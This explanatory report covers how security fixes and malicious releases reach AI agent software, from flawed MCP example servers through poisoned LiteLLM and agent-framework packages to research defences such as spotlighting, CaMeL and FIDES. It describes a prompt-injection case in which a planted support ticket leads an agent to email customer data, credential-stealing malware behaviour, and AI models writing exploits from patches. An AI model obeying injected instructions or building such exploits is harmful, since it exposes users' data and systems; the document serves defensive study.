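When Anthropic introduced MCP, it published example servers to show developers how to write their own. The security company Trend Micro found that one of them, which let an agent use a SQLite database, inserted outside text directly into SQL queries. In *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, Trend Micro describes an attack on a customer support agent that uses this server. The attacker submits a support ticket whose text ends the intended query early and adds a second ticket, marked as open, with instructions for the model. When the agent later reads the open tickets, it takes this one as genuine and follows the instructions, in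 this example by emailing a file of customer data to the attacker.

Anthropic archived the repository on 29 May 2025, which made it read-only. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the server was an archived demonstration, and it planned no patch. By then people had forked or copied the repository more than 5,000 times.

Anthropic had a fair case. The code was clearly labelled as a reference implementation not meant for production, as Trend Micro acknowledges. Companies would also publish fewer examples if they had to maintain every one forever. But developers learn from reference code and reuse it, particularly when it comes from the company that designed the protocol.

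Trend Micro's estimate of the damage is less certain than its account of the flaw. It concludes that the flawed code is now in thousands of agents, many probably in production, but it counted copies, not running systems. Developers often fork a repository only to read it or propose a change. Anthropic also kept its example servers in one repository, so the 5,000 copies probably include many whose owners never used the SQLite server. The number of exposed agents could be anywhere from a few to several thousand.

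A similar flaw in Anthropic's server for Postgres, another database, left better evidence of continued use. The server was supposed to let agents read a database without changing it. It opened a read-only transaction, a session in which Postgres refuses any change, and ran the agent's query inside it. But it accepted several commands at once. An attacker could send one command that closed the transaction and a second that deleted every table, and by then nothing prevented the deletion. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) gives the dates:

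| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic publishes the server with the flaw |
| 27 November 2024 | A security researcher reports it |
| 1 April 2025 | Datadog, unaware of the first report, reports it again and supplies a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | Datadog sends the patch to Zed Industries, which maintains a fork; Zed releases a fixed version the same day |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes its own code and archives the repository |
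| 21 August 2025 | The packages on npm and Docker Hub are still unpatched |

The repair reached Anthropic's repository 183 days after the first report, but the npm package that people install never received it. Anthropic marked the server as deprecated in July, yet in August people and automated systems were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week. Even if only a small share of these downloads were for real use, operators were newly installing a server with a published flaw that had already been patched in the repository.

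Copying can also speed up a fix, as when the maintainers of Zed's fork needed less than a day. Users of the original did not get the patch automatically, because the fork is a separate package with a different name. Update tools check for newer versions of the package a project already uses, and there were none, so developers had to learn about the fork and switch to it by hand.

It is uncertain how many other MCP servers have no active maintainer. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 entries from six online directories and discarded about half as placeholders, inactive forks or otherwise of little value. Of the remaining 8,060 servers, 40.9% had received an update within the previous 90 days and 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year.

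The last figure is odd because MCP became public only in November 2024 and the team collected its data in 2025. A server inactive for over a year must have received its last update within weeks of the launch or before it. Some of these entries may be older projects that the directories listed by mistake. Inactivity is also an imperfect sign of neglect, because a small, finished tool may need no changes until somebody finds a flaw in it.

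### Forks and copied files

A patch from Anthropic would not have repaired the existing copies of its SQLite server. A fork has its own history, and its owner has to merge each change from the original. If the owner has modified the same lines, they have to resolve the conflict by hand. Trend Micro therefore tells developers how to find and rewrite the flawed queries in their own copies.

Copied files are even harder to trace, because copying a file into a project adds no entry to the manifest for scanning tools to look up. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) found 690,500 cases of copying in a random 0.1% sample of the changes in a vast archive of open-source code. The copied material was already a median of 155 days out of date. Only 4.3% of copies had a record of where the code came from, and only 2.0% had a record of the version,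 which a developer would need to match a copy to an advisory.

The team then searched the full archive for copies of code with known vulnerabilities and found 17,314 changes that had added such a copy. Most of these changes had copied a whole library into the project, a practice known as vendoring. Fixes from the original projects had reached between 47% and 84% of the copies. That is more than one might expect when no tool reports the problem, but the true share is probably lower, because the method recognises only exact copies and edited copies are harder to find and repair.

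These figures cover open-source software in general. No comparable count exists for agent projects, where copying may well be more common because developers often start from example code.

Copying can also delay a fix for developers who only depend on a project that contains copied code. GDAL, a library for map data, includes code from the image library LibTIFF. When LibTIFF's developers fixed a vulnerability, GDAL's maintainers applied the fix within 3 days, but it took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL. He et al. also describe PointCloudLibrary, whose developers had copied code from the compression library zlib. A flaw that zlib's developers had fixed remained in the copy for nearly nine years.

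## When running systems receive the fix

A running program keeps using the code it loaded when it started, so releasing a fix doesn't change agents that are already running. An operator has to hear of the release, download it, test it, usually rebuild the files they deploy, and restart the program, then do the same for every other copy. After Google fixed the critical flaw CVE-2026-4810 in its Agent Development Kit (ADK) in April 2026, it told customers to redeploy the upgraded framework in production and to upgrade any copy of ADK's web interface on their own machines, according to *CVE-2026-4810* (2026), a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

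The danger of a delay depends on when attackers are able to use the flaw. If *A* is the day when they can first exploit it and *I* is the day when an operator installs the fix, the operator is exposed for

E = max(0, I − A)

days. An operator who updates after 60 days is exposed for 58 of them if attackers need two days to start, and for none if attackers need 90. *A* can also fall before the release, in which case even an operator who updates within the hour has been exposed for a while. Installing the fix doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside or cancel the passwords they copied, so operators who were exposed also need to look for signs of a break-in.

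### Hosted services and self-hosted software

The provider of a hosted service runs the software and can install a fix once for all its customers, while each operator of self-hosted software has to update their own copy. Three companies disclosed similar flaws in July and August 2026 that show this difference. Each flaw let someone run an agent's tools without the authorisation the software should have required.

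Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a hosted harness in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. A logged-in user could make the harness run a tool without involving the model, bypassing the security controls around it. By 31 July, AWS had changed its servers to reject such requests. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the bulletin about the flaw, was published on 4 August, when customers were already protected and had nothing to install.

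Google's ADK can require confirmation before an agent runs a tool, but someone able to alter the session history could forge that confirmation. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists 2.5.0 as the first fixed version. Vercel publishes packages that connect coding agents to its AI software kit. In two of these packages, untrusted code inside the agent's sandbox could call tools outside the sandbox that the model had not called.

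| | AWS's hosted harness | Google's ADK | Vercel's two packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the public record | 4 August 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| Fix | A change to AWS's servers by 31 July | Version 2.5.0 | Versions 1.0.29 and 1.0.28 |
| Who had to install it | AWS | Each operator with an earlier version | Each operator with an earlier version |

Some of Vercel's users may not have realised that they had to act. The description in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-64650* names the package for a coding agent called OpenCode, but otherwise covers the adapter for OpenAI's Codex. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) reproduces the other record, which also names the OpenCode package and gives a different fixed version. A Codex adapter user who searches both descriptions for their package's name could easily conclude that neither applies to them.

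When a running system gets a fix depends on who runs the code, whichever company wrote it. On 23 July, AWS published *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), about a flaw in the Python software kit for the same AgentCore service. Developers install this kit in their own programs, so anyone with a version before 1.18.1 had to upgrade, as Google's and Vercel's users did.

Self-hosting operators also have to keep upgrading. An ADK operator who moved to version 1.28.1 to fix the April flaw was still exposed to the one published in July. OSV's record lists no fixed version in the 1.x series, so the operator had to move up a major version, which can require changes to their own code. Then, on 9 September, Google published another flaw, which, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79696* (2026), affects versions 2.0.0 to 2.6.0 when a common testing tool is also installed. It had the maximum severity score of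 10 and, like the PALChain gaps, came from an incomplete list of things to forbid.

The September record doesn't list the 1.x series as affected. An operator who left 1.x for 2.5.0 because of the July flaw may therefore have acquired a worse one and had to upgrade again, to 2.7.0, six weeks later. They were still right to upgrade in July, since probably nobody outside Google and the finder knew about the second flaw then. But experiences like this make people slower to install the next update.

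Hosting has drawbacks too. A flaw in a hosted service exposes every customer until the provider acts, and customers can't update early or inspect the repair. AWS's bulletin doesn't give the date the flaw first appeared or indicate whether anyone had used it, so customers worried about the weeks before 31 July have to search their own logs. They know to do that only because AWS published the flaw. By Check Point's account, Cloudflare did not publish the flaws in workerd. Hosting is still clearly better for getting a fix installed quickly.

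Both kinds of user can limit the damage in advance. The AWS flaw gave access only to the tools a customer had configured, so it posed little risk for an agent with two harmless tools. The Vercel record advises people who can't upgrade yet to keep untrusted code away from the harness, or to give it no sensitive tools.

### Flowise and Langflow

Flowise and Langflow are visual builders that many people host themselves. Attackers reportedly began exploiting a flaw in Flowise, CVE-2025-59528, almost seven months after its developers had patched it, but began exploiting one in Langflow, CVE-2026-33017, within a day of its disclosure.

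| Time | Flowise (CVE-2025-59528) | Langflow (CVE-2026-33017) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The developers release a patch | The flaw becomes public |
| Within 20 hours | No reported attack | First reported attack |
| Almost seven months | First reported attack, with 12,000 to 15,000 installations still reachable over the internet | |

The two delays are measured from different events. If the details of the Flowise flaw came out after the patch, the first reported attack came less than seven months after disclosure. Earlier attacks may also have gone unnoticed or unreported, so either delay may really have been shorter.

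An attacker could reach 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise installations over the internet. Some of these may already have had the patch or required a login, so the number an attacker could break into was probably smaller, though it might still have been thousands.

The two cases call for different precautions from operators. An operator who checks for new advisories once a week, at a time unrelated to when they appear, has a 20/168 chance, or about 12%, of seeing a particular one within 20 hours. A daily check raises the chance to 20/24, or about 83%, but the operator still has to test and install the fix in the time left. Few volunteers or small companies can do that reliably. Against an attack as fast as the one on Langflow, most of them depend on precautions they have already taken, such as keeping the program off the public internet. A monthly check would have been enough to get the Flowise patch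 installed in time.

### How soon attacks begin

The broadest records don't yet show that AI is making attackers faster, though the Langflow case may suggest it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its catalogue when it has reliable evidence of an attack. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, Lbath and colleagues found that the median wait between record and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of the flaws were in the catalogue on or before the day of the record. Neither measure showed a trend. Public exploit code appeared a little later in 2026, a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

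Figures that Lbath and colleagues cite from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, seem to conflict with this. Mandiant put the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 5 days for 2023, and an estimated −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks came before the patch on average.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose attackers first used one flaw 60 days before its patch and four others 1, 3, 5 and 16 days after theirs. The mean is

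(−60 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 16) / 5 = −7

but the median is 3. A single flaw that attackers knew about for two months is enough to make the average negative, even though most attacks still came after the patch. Mandiant's figures are means and the catalogue figures are medians, so the two can move quite differently.

The two measures also cover different periods. Most of the fall in Mandiant's figures came between 2018 and 2023, and the catalogue data start in 2022, too late to show much of it. Lbath and colleagues point out that this was before language models were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't explain that part of the fall. Mandiant also starts counting from the patch, while the catalogue measure starts from the CVE record.

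The 90-day limit also leaves out slow cases, so a flaw that CISA listed seven months after its record would not count towards the median. The catalogue figures therefore describe flaws that attackers exploited early, and an operator can't use them to estimate how likely a given flaw is to be exploited early.

In demonstrations, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model wrote working exploits for browser engines within hours, starting from public patches. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out. But most attackers probably had no access to such models during the period the catalogue data cover. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, and GLM 5.3 came out in August 2026, after the data end in mid-July.

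Attackers may also have had little need to act quickly. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by Verizon that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. An attacker who can still break in through an old flaw gains little by rushing to exploit a new one. If operators get better at fixing old flaws, attackers will have more reason to hurry.

Lbath and colleagues leave open whether defenders have kept up with a larger number of flaws, or attackers don't yet use these models at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that in November attackers' AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images, and that CISA added it to the catalogue. This is only one case, and prompt patching doesn't help against a flaw that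 has no patch. But it happened after the period that the data cover, so the flat medians are weak evidence about 2027.

### When a hint is enough

All these measures count from a patch or a public record. Attackers may get their first clue earlier, when a maintainer puts a fix in the project's public code for review. Madhavapeddy (2026), a Cambridge computer scientist and a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, argues that AI agents can now build an exploit from the mere rumour of a flaw, which would make knowing that a flaw exists more useful to an attacker than seeing the fix.

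The argument began with a fix to cohttp, an OCaml library for web programs. Madhavapeddy opened a public pull request with the fix, expecting a few days of discussion and a release within a week or two. Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack "within about ten minutes (!)" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Madhavapeddy also tried to find the exploit with AI agents. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, wrote an exploit in under a minute from a vague description, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as adding that an attacker could have done this well before the public patch.

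The ten-minute attack may have been a coincidence, since automated scanners try common attacks on public websites all day and this flaw was of a very common type. That is hard to rule out without a record of the site's traffic before the pull request. The test with DeepSeek is stronger evidence because it shows directly that a rough description can be enough. However, it covered only one flaw of a familiar kind, and the tester knew the flaw was there. A subtler flaw in a larger program might take an agent much longer.

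Another embargo failed in May 2026 after a security researcher linked to a public code change without comment, which people in the field have learned to read as a sign of a security fix. Someone else worked out the flaw from the change, without any privileged information, and published a working exploit five days before the embargo was due to end (Jericho, 2026, *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*).

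The other case involved the programming language PHP. According to a timeline quoted by Willison, the security company Wiz reported its findings on 24 August, PHP's team acknowledged them on 21 September, and the fixed releases came out on 21 October, 58 days after the report and well within the usual 90. In what appears to be the same case, Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported one PHP flaw within six weeks and that attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. When several parties find the same flaw independently, perfect secrecy by the first may not help.

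If Madhavapeddy is even partly right, systems are most at risk after a fix appears in the public code but before it is released, because attackers can read the change and operators have nothing to install. The fixes for socket.io and sqlite-mcp both had such a gap. Maintainers could once treat it as a minor lapse, but for a serious flaw they should now finish the fix in a private copy of the code and publish the change and the release together.

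Fewer people can review and test a private fix, and many fixes for agent software are incomplete even after public review. Keeping the fix private also doesn't stop others from finding the flaw independently. The alternative is to give up most of the secrecy, as the Linux developers have done by treating flaws found with language models as already public. Like a private fix, this shortens the time in which attackers know more than operators, provided that a release follows quickly. Madhavapeddy's answer is faster patching and release, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Early notice to selected dependents becomes harder to justify under either policy, because any recipient might reveal a hint of the flaw.

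Even a quickly released fix may reach attackers before it reaches operators. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, wrote on Hacker News that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. Craig-Wood releases the fix without waiting and writes "CVE-PENDING" in the changelog. Releasing first is right, since users who read the changelog can update at once. But attackers can search for "CVE-PENDING" too, while operators who rely on alerts tied to CVE numbers may not get one for most of a month.

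### Silent updates

Some software updates itself silently, without waiting for operators. Lbath and colleagues cite two studies, from 2009 and 2015, for the best available figures. Silent updates patched half of 8.4 million vulnerable computers in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days to reach half.

A simple model shows where that difference matters. If a constant share of the remaining computers updates each day, the share still unpatched after *t* days is

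U(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the time to patch the first half. Putting in the two measured values and the waits reported for Langflow and Flowise, with seven months as roughly 205 days, gives:

| | Unpatched after 20 hours | Unpatched after 205 days |
|---|---|---|
| Silent updates (h = 27) | 98% | 0.5% |
| Manual updates (h = 41) | 99% | 3% |

Silent updating at the measured speed would have made almost no difference to an attack that started within a day, but over seven months it would have left about a sixth as many computers exposed. The model overstates how fast both methods update computers, because the people who haven't updated after a month tend to be the ones who never check. In companies, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to another study that Lbath and colleagues cite.

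It isn't clear how far these results apply to agent software. A finished coding assistant on someone's laptop can update itself much as a browser does, but a framework is usually a library inside another program and can't safely replace itself while that program runs. The nearest equivalent is for developers to merge security updates and redeploy automatically once their tests pass. Lbath and colleagues recommend that operators do this and measure how long each fix takes to deploy, but they describe the advice as their own deduction from the evidence.

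Operators who wait to install a fix often have sensible reasons, most obviously the fear of breaking something that works. In a study of automated security updates that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of the updates and 3% broke the build. At that rate, a team that installs 50 a year can expect one or two failures. That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of closing 50 known flaws, but the 3% doesn't include updates that build correctly and then misbehave. Such updates may well be more common with agents, where a small change in a prompt or a tool's description can alter what the model does.

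Others have checked and decided that they aren't exposed. The Vercel flaw recorded in NVD could be exploited only on Linux, during an active session that offered tools from outside the sandbox, and with untrusted code running inside it. An operator who runs only their own code could reasonably leave that update until the next planned release. The risk is that they forget why they waited and run the agent on someone else's repository before updating.

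Restarting an agent can also interrupt tasks that have been running for hours, and on a small team the person who set up the server may have moved on to other work. Some operators wait on purpose in case the new release turns out to be malicious.

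## When the update itself is malicious

Those operators have good reason to be wary, because a package registry accepts a new release from anyone who holds the project's publishing credential. This is often a token, a secret string that maintainers store in the build system that tests and packages their code. An attacker who copies the token can upload a release under the project's name. If the attacker numbers it as the next patch release, every project that depends on the package with a flexible version range and no lock file will pick it up at the next install, just as it would a fix.

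Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, often with names that resemble a well-known one, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). A hijacked package is more dangerous because it already has users. The malware in these attacks usually searches for more credentials, including other projects' publishing tokens, which the attackers can use to hijack those projects too.

### Two releases of agent-framework

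On 12 November 2026 Microsoft published version 1.26.0 of agent-framework, a small Python package that mainly installs the other parts of Microsoft Agent Framework. It has about 41,000 downloads a week. Five days later somebody else published the next two versions. The times below come from three security companies that examined the releases: Wiz, in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026); Endor Labs, in *agent-framework compromised*; and Aikido, in *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*.

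| Time on 17 November (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | Version 1.26.1 appears on PyPI |
| By 20:38 | Endor Labs detects the malware, by its own account |
| 21:08 | Version 1.26.2 appears, with the same malware slightly changed |
| By 21:13 | Version 1.26.1 is gone, and 1.26.2 is now the latest release |
| Between about 21:20 and 21:30 | Version 1.26.2 is gone too |

The malware was therefore available for 45 to 55 minutes, and for most of that time a security company had already spotted it. Removing the first malicious version didn't protect anyone who requested the newest release a few minutes later, because they got the second.

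Both versions put a file ending in .pth into the folder where Python keeps its packages. Python runs such files whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if nobody used the agent framework. It copied settings whose names contained words such as "TOKEN" or "PASSWORD", including those of other running programs. It also copied files with saved logins for Git, npm, Docker and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and requested temporary Azure access tokens using the identity of the machine it ran on. Version 1.26.2 also copied tokens from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. It used different file names, so an operator who searched only for the first version's files would have missed it.

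The attackers sent everything to a free address on webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web requests. Read confirmed that the address had captured at most 50 requests. That is plausible, because at the usual rate people would have downloaded the package about 200 times in those minutes, counting all versions, and many would have chosen an older one. There may have been fewer than 50 victims, since one machine could send a new request every time Python started. But a single request from a company's build system could contain credentials for much of its cloud infrastructure.

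How the attackers got in is still unclear. Read found no 1.26.1 release in the project's public repository and no malicious code on its main branch, which suggests that the attackers built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI. Microsoft's account, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), confirms that the uploads were unauthorised and that the repository did not contain the malicious code, but gives no cause.

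PyPI could stop new downloads but not delete the copies people already had. Taylor tells operators to look for the two versions in lock files, container images, caches and internal copies of the registry. Anyone who installed one should replace every credential the machine could reach and rebuild the machine from a clean image, since going back to 1.26.0 on the same machine isn't enough.

The attack also interrupted the release of genuine fixes. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft took the repository offline as a precaution, and that it was still closed on 1 December with no date for reopening. Taylor advised users to pin version 1.26.0 until further notice. That is sensible advice, but if someone finds an ordinary flaw in 1.26.0, those users will have to wait for the repair.

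### LiteLLM and the scanner

An attack in March 2026 reached far more people. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface, and some agent frameworks and MCP servers depend on it. The attack probably began with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for known flaws. According to Microsoft, attackers put malware into Trivy's official releases on 19 March, using access left over from an earlier break-in that Trivy's developers had not fully cleaned up. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system, and this probably gave the attackers the means to publish LiteLLM releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes this as the suspected route, while PyPI states it as fact.

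At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. Like the agent-framework malware, the code collected passwords, keys and cloud credentials. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded part of LiteLLM, but installing 1.82.8 was enough because it used a .pth file.

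The two official accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them, blocking further installs while it investigated. PyPI's figure is more plausible. It counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions, which would be about 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, or about 780 a minute over 152 minutes. People normally download all versions of LiteLLM combined about 1,700 times a minute.

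PyPI infers from the same figures that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs take the newest version. The share may be lower, because 24 March was a Tuesday and the 1,700 downloads a minute is an average over the whole week, including the weekend. Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys* cites 3.4 million downloads in one day, or nearly 2,400 a minute, which would put the share at about a third. Installs that take the newest version would also receive a genuine fix within minutes of its release.

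Developers who had pinned an older version were safe. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running it as a server, lists exact versions of its dependencies and did not use the compromised releases. Some people got the malware without choosing LiteLLM themselves, because another package they used depended on it and accepted a range of versions.

LiteLLM's maintainers stopped publishing while they checked their release process, and released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Two other Python packages suffered similar attacks in 2026. StepSecurity reports that attackers uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask within 35 minutes, using the project's real publishing credentials. In June, attackers used a stolen token to publish two malicious versions of pantheon-agents, according to Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h*. The malicious releases did not come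 through either project's public repository, so reviewing changes there would not have revealed them.

### How quickly defenders catch malicious releases

PyPI's report also gives times for telnyx, another popular package that attackers hijacked in the same campaign as LiteLLM.

| | LiteLLM | telnyx | agent-framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| From upload to first report or detection | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min | Under 3 min |
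| From upload to removal or quarantine | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min | 45 to 55 min |

Anyone who had waited a day before installing these releases would have avoided all three. But three cases are too few to estimate how often a one-day wait would work. All three packages are popular, so many people could have noticed something wrong, and malware that nobody has found can't appear in such a table.

People discovered the LiteLLM malware partly by luck. Trend Micro notes that they noticed it because a bug made it start endless copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The attackers may have tried to suppress the warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by the company that first reported the release to PyPI, describes how someone using the owner's account closed the public GitHub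 issue about the attack while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

### What a waiting period gains and costs

A developer can tell a package manager to ignore any release less than *d* days old. Willison called such waiting periods probably the best current defence, in the hope that someone else will spot the attack first. Waiting can work even if everyone does it, because discovery doesn't always depend on someone installing the release. The LiteLLM malware was noticed only after it crashed somebody's machine, but security companies also scan new packages as soon as they appear, and Endor Labs found the agent-framework malware in minutes without a victim. Waiting gives those scanners time to work and the registry time to act on what they find.

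Waiting *d* days also delays genuine fixes. Users stay exposed for up to *d* extra days, or the full *d* if attackers can already exploit the flaw.

Suppose that *m* malicious releases a year would reach a group of projects, that defenders catch a share F(d) of them within *d* days, and that each day of waiting leads to *k* break-ins a year through flaws that already have a fix. The expected number of break-ins is then

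B(d) = m × (1 − F(d)) + k × d

The first term falls as the wait gets longer, and the second rises.

In an example with invented figures, 100 projects always install the newest release. Malicious releases would reach five of the projects each year, and each one installed causes a break-in. Defenders catch 90% of malicious releases within one day, 95% within three, 98% within seven and 99% within fourteen. Each project also needs ten fixes a year for flaws that attackers can already use, and each day's delay in installing a fix carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a break-in. Every day of waiting therefore adds 100 × 10 / 2,000 = 0.5 break-ins a year across the group.

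| Waiting period | Break-ins from malicious releases | Break-ins from delayed fixes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 1 day | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 days | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 7 days | 0.10 | 3.50 | 3.60 |
| 14 days | 0.05 | 7.00 | 7.05 |

A one-day wait is best here, and a two-week wait is worse than none. That result depends heavily on the assumed risk from known flaws. If the daily chance of a break-in were 1 in 20,000, the totals for one, three and seven days would be 0.55, 0.40 and 0.45, and three days would be best. For a flaw like the one in Langflow, which attackers reached within a day, even a short wait could be harmful. The first day brings most of the benefit under both risk assumptions because the assumed detection times, like the measured ones, are mostly short.

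Operators who update rarely should expect a less even delay. With a seven-day wait and monthly updates, a fix released three days before this month's update is not installed until the next one. Over many fixes, the average delay still rises by only seven days, but a few fixes arrive a whole month later than they would have without the wait.

### Letting security fixes through

The usual way to avoid break-ins from delayed fixes is to exempt security fixes from the wait. If every fix in the example could be installed immediately, the column for delayed fixes would drop to zero, and a seven-day wait for other updates would leave 0.10 break-ins a year instead of 3.60.

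If security fixes can skip the waiting period, the tool needs a reliable way to recognise them. An attacker with a stolen publishing token controls the version number, description and release notes, so they can label malware an urgent fix and bypass the wait if the tool trusts the label. The tool should rely on an advisory that someone other than the publisher has checked, such as an entry in GitHub's reviewed database. An advisory on the project's own page is weaker evidence because the attacker may also have taken over the maintainer's GitHub account, as FutureSearch suspected at LiteLLM.

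The exemption should also cover only the version the advisory names. Suppose an advisory gives 1.4.3 as the fixed version, and an attacker publishes a malicious 1.4.4 the next day. A tool that responds to the advisory by installing the newest release will install the malware, while one that installs 1.4.3 gets the fix and still holds 1.4.4 for the waiting period.

Some tools already support part of this. According to PyPI, developers using uv, a newer package manager for Python, can set a waiting period, such as three days, for one project or for everything on their computer. Version 26.0 of pip accepts a fixed cut-off date, and in April PyPI expected version 26.1 to add a relative period like uv's. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar update tool, skip the wait for security updates by default. The pip and uv settings that PyPI describes have no such exception, so a developer who wants an urgent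 fix has to override the wait by hand. If a team uses both kinds of tool, Dependabot could propose a fix on the first day that pip then blocks. PyPI therefore recommends combining a waiting period with a scanner that reports known flaws.

An exemption also can't apply until the tool has an advisory for the fix. By September, GitHub's reviews typically took about six weeks, so a tool that relied on GitHub's advisory database alone would have delayed most fixes for the full seven days. Fixes that maintainers release without an advisory get no exemption either. In the example, these delays move the result back towards 3.60, which is a reason to keep the wait to a day or so until reviews speed up.

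If an urgent release has no reviewed advisory, an operator can compare the package with the project's public code before overriding the waiting period. That check would have raised suspicion about agent-framework 1.26.1, which had no matching release in Microsoft's repository. It is less useful when attackers have compromised the project's own release process, as they did at Trivy.

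## How defences from research enter agent frameworks

The advisories and tools that help a security fix reach its users all rely on version numbers to separate protected users from exposed ones. A defence from a research paper has no such version number, so users get no warning that their agent framework lacks it. A maintainer who never reads the paper has not ignored a vulnerability report.

A defence from research often needs information that the framework doesn't keep, whereas a fix usually changes a few lines of the maintainers' own code. For example, a framework normally records that text came from a tool, but not whether a stranger could have written it. Adding that record may mean changing every tool.

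### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting requires the least change to a framework. A model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and often can't distinguish the two. The program therefore alters the untrusted text before passing it to the model. It also adds a note to the system prompt, the developers' standing instructions, with a description of the alteration and an instruction never to obey the altered text.

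Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Delimiting puts symbols before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between the words, so that "In this manner" becomes "In^this^manner". Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read.

The team wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When asked to summarise them, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in roughly half the cases or more. Delimiters cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so the team recommends it only for stronger models.

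Spotlighting's protection against an attacker who knows the method depends on how it is implemented. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters, because an attacker can type the closing symbol and continue as if outside the document. They also suggest using a new random marker for every request. If the marker has five characters, each drawn from 50 possibilities, an attacker has a 1 in 50⁵ chance of guessing it, or about 1 in 312 million. A simple letter-substitution code fails because the attacker can write the instruction in that code beforehand, and the program's own encoding then turns it back into plain English. A maintainer who adopted fixed delimiters could truthfully call the feature spotlighting, but it would lack the details that protect against an informed attacker.

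Google tested the method by inserting markers into emails every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that the markers helped mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger an attack, and that they would probably work badly against attacks in some languages. If the markers work mainly by breaking up phrases, the model isn't really learning whose text it is reading.

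### Separating control from untrusted data

A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists two systems that implement it, CaMeL and FIDES. In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in March 2025, the model proposes actions and a program outside the model uses fixed rules to decide whether to run them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES.

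Suppose a user asks a FIDES agent to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

1. A tool fetches the emails and labels them untrusted. The framework stores them in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The summary goes into another variable, also untrusted.
3. The main model calls the messaging tool, with the colleague as recipient and the second variable as the message.
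4. Before the call runs, the framework checks the labels. The choice of tool and the recipient both came from the user's request, so the rule allows the call.

An instruction hidden in an email can still spoil the summary, but it can't choose the tool or the recipient.

Labels can also protect secrets. Anything derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels, so only people who may read all the sources may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the case of Alex, whose agent reads one email from Priya with unreleased sales figures and another from Marco asking about them. The permitted readers of a reply based on both are

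{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the agent may not send it to Marco without asking.

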